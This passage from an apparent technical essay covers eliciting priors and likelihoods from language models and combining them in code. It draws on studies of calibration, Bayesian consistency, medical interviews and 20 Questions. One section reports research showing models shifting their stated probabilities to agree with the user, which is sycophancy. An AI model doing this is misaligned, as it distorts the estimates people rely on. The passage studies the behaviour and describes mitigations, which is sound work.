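The answer tokens look well calibrated for sepsis only by coincidence. Their probabilities always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, whoever the patient was, which was close to the actual rate of sepsis. Neither method could tell sick patients from healthy ones. Given one patient with a condition and one without it, a useless score ranks the sick patient higher half the time. The answer tokens ranked the sick patient higher 49.9% of the time on average, and the stated percentages did so 50.9% of the time.

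Using such a number as a prior can badly distort the result. If 11% of patients have heart failure, a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 10 should raise the probability to 55%, but starting from a prior of 33% raises it to 83%.

The models had processed more information than their answers contained. When Gao and colleagues trained XGBoost on the models' internal activity, it did almost as well on sepsis as the baseline. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) similarly reports that the probabilities models stated in four medical settings left out some information relevant to their decisions. But Gao and colleagues' baseline had the advantage of learning from other patients at the same hospital, and both language models date from 2023 or 2024. Their results are a good reason to take a prior from local records where these exist, though newer models may give better estimates.

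### Whether a model's own probabilities fit together

If a model's prior, likelihoods and posterior all came from one consistent set of beliefs, multiplying the prior by the likelihoods would reproduce the posterior. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this on base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, they measured how probable "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" were as endings to a sentence about the speaker's favourite author, first without and then with a statement that the speaker prefers reading social observers. In a separate run, they named the author first and measured the probability of that statement. This gave them a prior, a posterior and a likelihood for each author.

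Over 6,460 comparisons, the change in the log odds between two answers correlated with the model's own log likelihood ratio. The correlation was higher in larger models, at 0.66 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. But correlation doesn't measure whether the changes were large enough, and a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The changes were too small in every model. In the models for which Imran and colleagues list figures, the log odds moved by 0.30 to 0.48 for each unit of the log likelihood ratio, which corresponds to an evidence weight well below 1 if the prior weight is 1. Random errors in the likelihoods would also lower these figures, so the models may have underweighted the evidence less than the figures suggest.

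In *BayesBench*, Samanta (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models accumulated evidence better, but this did not reliably improve their final predictions, which is a reason to compute the final prediction in code.

The order of the questions can also change the numbers. In Vitali and Banaji's hospital problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a posterior of exactly 100% in all 210 sessions in which it had to state its likelihoods first. When it gave its prior and posterior first, its median posterior was 95%. The models usually estimate that no nurses perform surgery, and this likelihood of zero overrides any prior. A program can replace zeros with a small number, but the user has to choose that number.

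*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires an overall probability to equal the weighted average over the possible cases. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of loose memory, an 80% chance of a same-day repair if the memory is loose, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Its overall probability of a same-day repair should then be 38%. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models. Persistent violations occurred on particular questions, were unrelated to the length of the model's reasoning, and were a sign of wrong answers. A program could therefore also ask the model for the overall probability and flag the question for human review if the answer differs from the calculated figure.

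Combining a model's prior and likelihoods exactly by Bayes' rule can give a worse answer than a cruder method. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to update its beliefs. Some came close to Bayes' rule and others looked like learned rules of thumb, but the rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities don't describe the world accurately. Suppose the prior odds are even and the evidence really favours a class by 4 to 1, but the model's likelihoods imply 16 to 1. Bayes' rule then gives that class a probability of 94%. A model that gives its log likelihood ratio half the proper weight gets 80%, which is correct. The low evidence weights that Imran and colleagues measured could partly compensate for exaggerated likelihoods in this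 way. If so, code that restores the full weight would make the answer worse.

### Keeping the user's opinion out of the likelihoods

A model may also change its probabilities to agree with its user, which is called sycophancy. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated this from reasonable updating in *BASIL*. They asked models for a prior, likelihoods and a posterior on questions such as how a conversation would end or whether an action was moral. They used the prior and likelihoods to calculate the posterior each model should have given. They then asked for the posterior twice more, first adding that another person expected the outcome, then that the user did. Another person's prediction may be real evidence, so they counted as sycophancy only the extra shift when the prediction was the user's.

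They found such shifts across several models. Whether a shift made the posterior less consistent with Bayes' rule depended on the model's other errors. Suppose a model's own prior and likelihoods imply a posterior of 67%. If the model answers 75% without the user's opinion and 85% with it, the opinion increases the error. If it answers 58% without the opinion and 67% with it, the opinion happens to cancel the error. Fine-tuning the models to give the posteriors implied by their own priors and likelihoods reduced both sycophancy and inconsistency.

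When a program combines the numbers outside the model, a simpler precaution is to leave the user's opinion out of the prompts used to get likelihoods. If the opinion deserves some weight, the program can add it as separate evidence with its own likelihood ratio.

### A doctor's interview run by a separate program

*MoBayes* divides the work this way in medical interviews. The language model converts each reply from a patient into a value for one symptom, with a confidence label such as "likely", and phrases the next question. It has no access to the probabilities. A separate program stores the priors and likelihoods, updates the posterior, and determines what to ask next and when to stop. Moving the system to another population only requires changing the stored numbers.

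On 50 simulated patients, the small model GPT-5.4-nano with this program named the right disease 78% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models that conducted the interview alone, did so 60% of the time. But the program's priors and likelihoods were nearly ideal, because they came from about a million records in the same synthetic data set as the test patients.

The advantage was less consistent when a language model supplied the likelihoods. On a benchmark based on medical exam questions, the small model with the program scored 76% on 50 cases, against 66% for the best large model alone. In a separate comparison on 100 cases, where every method used GPT-5.4-nano, the model with the program scored 70%, ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 71%, and the best alternative, a system of cooperating agents, scored 80%. Accurate likelihoods seem to account for much of the gain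 on the simulated patients.

### BED-LLM and the case against outside structure

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design for the game of 20 Questions. The model suggests candidate answers and possible questions. The program discards any candidate that conflicts with an earlier reply and assigns equal probabilities to the rest. The model then supplies the probability of a "yes" to each question for each remaining candidate.

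The program uses these likelihoods to calculate each question's expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the reply minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the player knew the answer to the game. In an illustration with famous people, "Is this person European?" has a gain of 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a gain of only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because the player would have to guess the reply even if they knew who the person was.

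Choudhury and colleagues had to choose which probabilities to request from the model, because the chance it gives to the same combination of events can depend on the order in which they are considered. Suppose it gives a fox a 20% chance, and a "yes" a 50% chance if the animal is a fox. The chance of "fox and yes" is then 10%. The same model might give "yes" a 40% chance overall, and a fox a 10% chance after a "yes", which makes the chance of "fox and yes" 4%. They chose the first order because a model can put a sensible probability on a yes-or-no reply more easily than on an open-ended list of animals.

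The table shows how often GPT-4o found the answer, in per cent, with the full method, with direct prompting, and with one part of the method changed:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Direct prompting with step-by-step reasoning | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| Probabilities requested in the other order | 70 | 55 | 26 |
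| Model picks the question itself | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Candidates not checked against earlier replies | 25 | 52 | 19 |

BED-LLM beat direct prompting by an average of 37.4 percentage points across all models and categories. Checking the candidates was essential because GPT-4o often suggested answers that earlier replies had ruled out.

Filbry and colleagues argue that current reasoning models may no longer need this structure. They rebuilt BED-LLM with three open reasoning models and compared it with a single prompt in an animal-guessing game. The prompt alone matched BED-LLM throughout the game and sometimes did better. This is good evidence that the models can do as well on this task without BED-LLM, but the prompt still contained much of its structure. It told the model to list up to ten possible animals, propose up to ten questions, calculate the expected information gain of each, and ask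 the best one.

The comparison also provides little evidence about stated priors, since BED-LLM treats all remaining candidates as equally likely. If a user knew that players choose a dog ten times as often as an okapi, they could add this to the program's prior with one line of code, whereas adding it to the prompt would rely on the model to use it correctly. Filbry and colleagues themselves recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's probabilities, both for consistency between conversations and to let people inspect them.

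The outside calculation is therefore most useful when the prior is known, there are few classes, and somebody needs to check the numbers. In the repair shop, a technician who doubts the 50% for loose memory can see the 30% and 40% used to calculate it and correct either one. Calculating outside the model also suits models that have to answer without reasoning. It adds little if the prompt already states every likelihood, because a reasoning model can do the arithmetic itself or write code for it, as Gemini did in ProteinWorld.

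### Many classes and dependent evidence

With many classes, small errors in the likelihoods add up. Suppose there are 101 equally common faults, and a message has a likelihood of 50% under the right one and 0.1% under each of the others. The right fault should get a posterior of 83%, but it gets only 33% if the model rounds every 0.1% up to 1%. Replacing zeros with a small number can cause the same problem. The number of questions also grows quickly. The 49 diseases and 314 symptoms in *MoBayes* require more than 15,000 likelihoods.

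Dependent evidence causes a different error. *MoBayes* multiplies the likelihoods of separate symptoms as if they were independent within each disease. If fever and chills always occur together, the program counts the same evidence twice. A species classifier can count a photograph's location twice in the same way.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much several reports from one source are worth. Each report is right 65% of the time, and the reports tend to be right or wrong together to varying degrees. With even prior odds, three reports that agree have these values:

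| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 65% |

Code that multiplies all three likelihoods gives 86% in every row, and code that counts the source once gives 65%. Both are wrong in the middle rows.

Shao and colleagues also told models to count only the first report from each source, in problems where two sources each gave three reports. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule in all 744 problems, and their typical error rose from almost zero to 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 problems, but its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. A simple rule can thus give worse answers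 than the model's own calculation if the rule is based on a wrong assumption about dependence.

The repair shop avoids part of this problem by asking for the likelihood of the whole message instead of one likelihood per symptom. If the customer writes again, the program can ask how probable the new message is given both the fault and the first message. Bayes' rule requires this likelihood when the messages are dependent, although it may be harder for the model to estimate.
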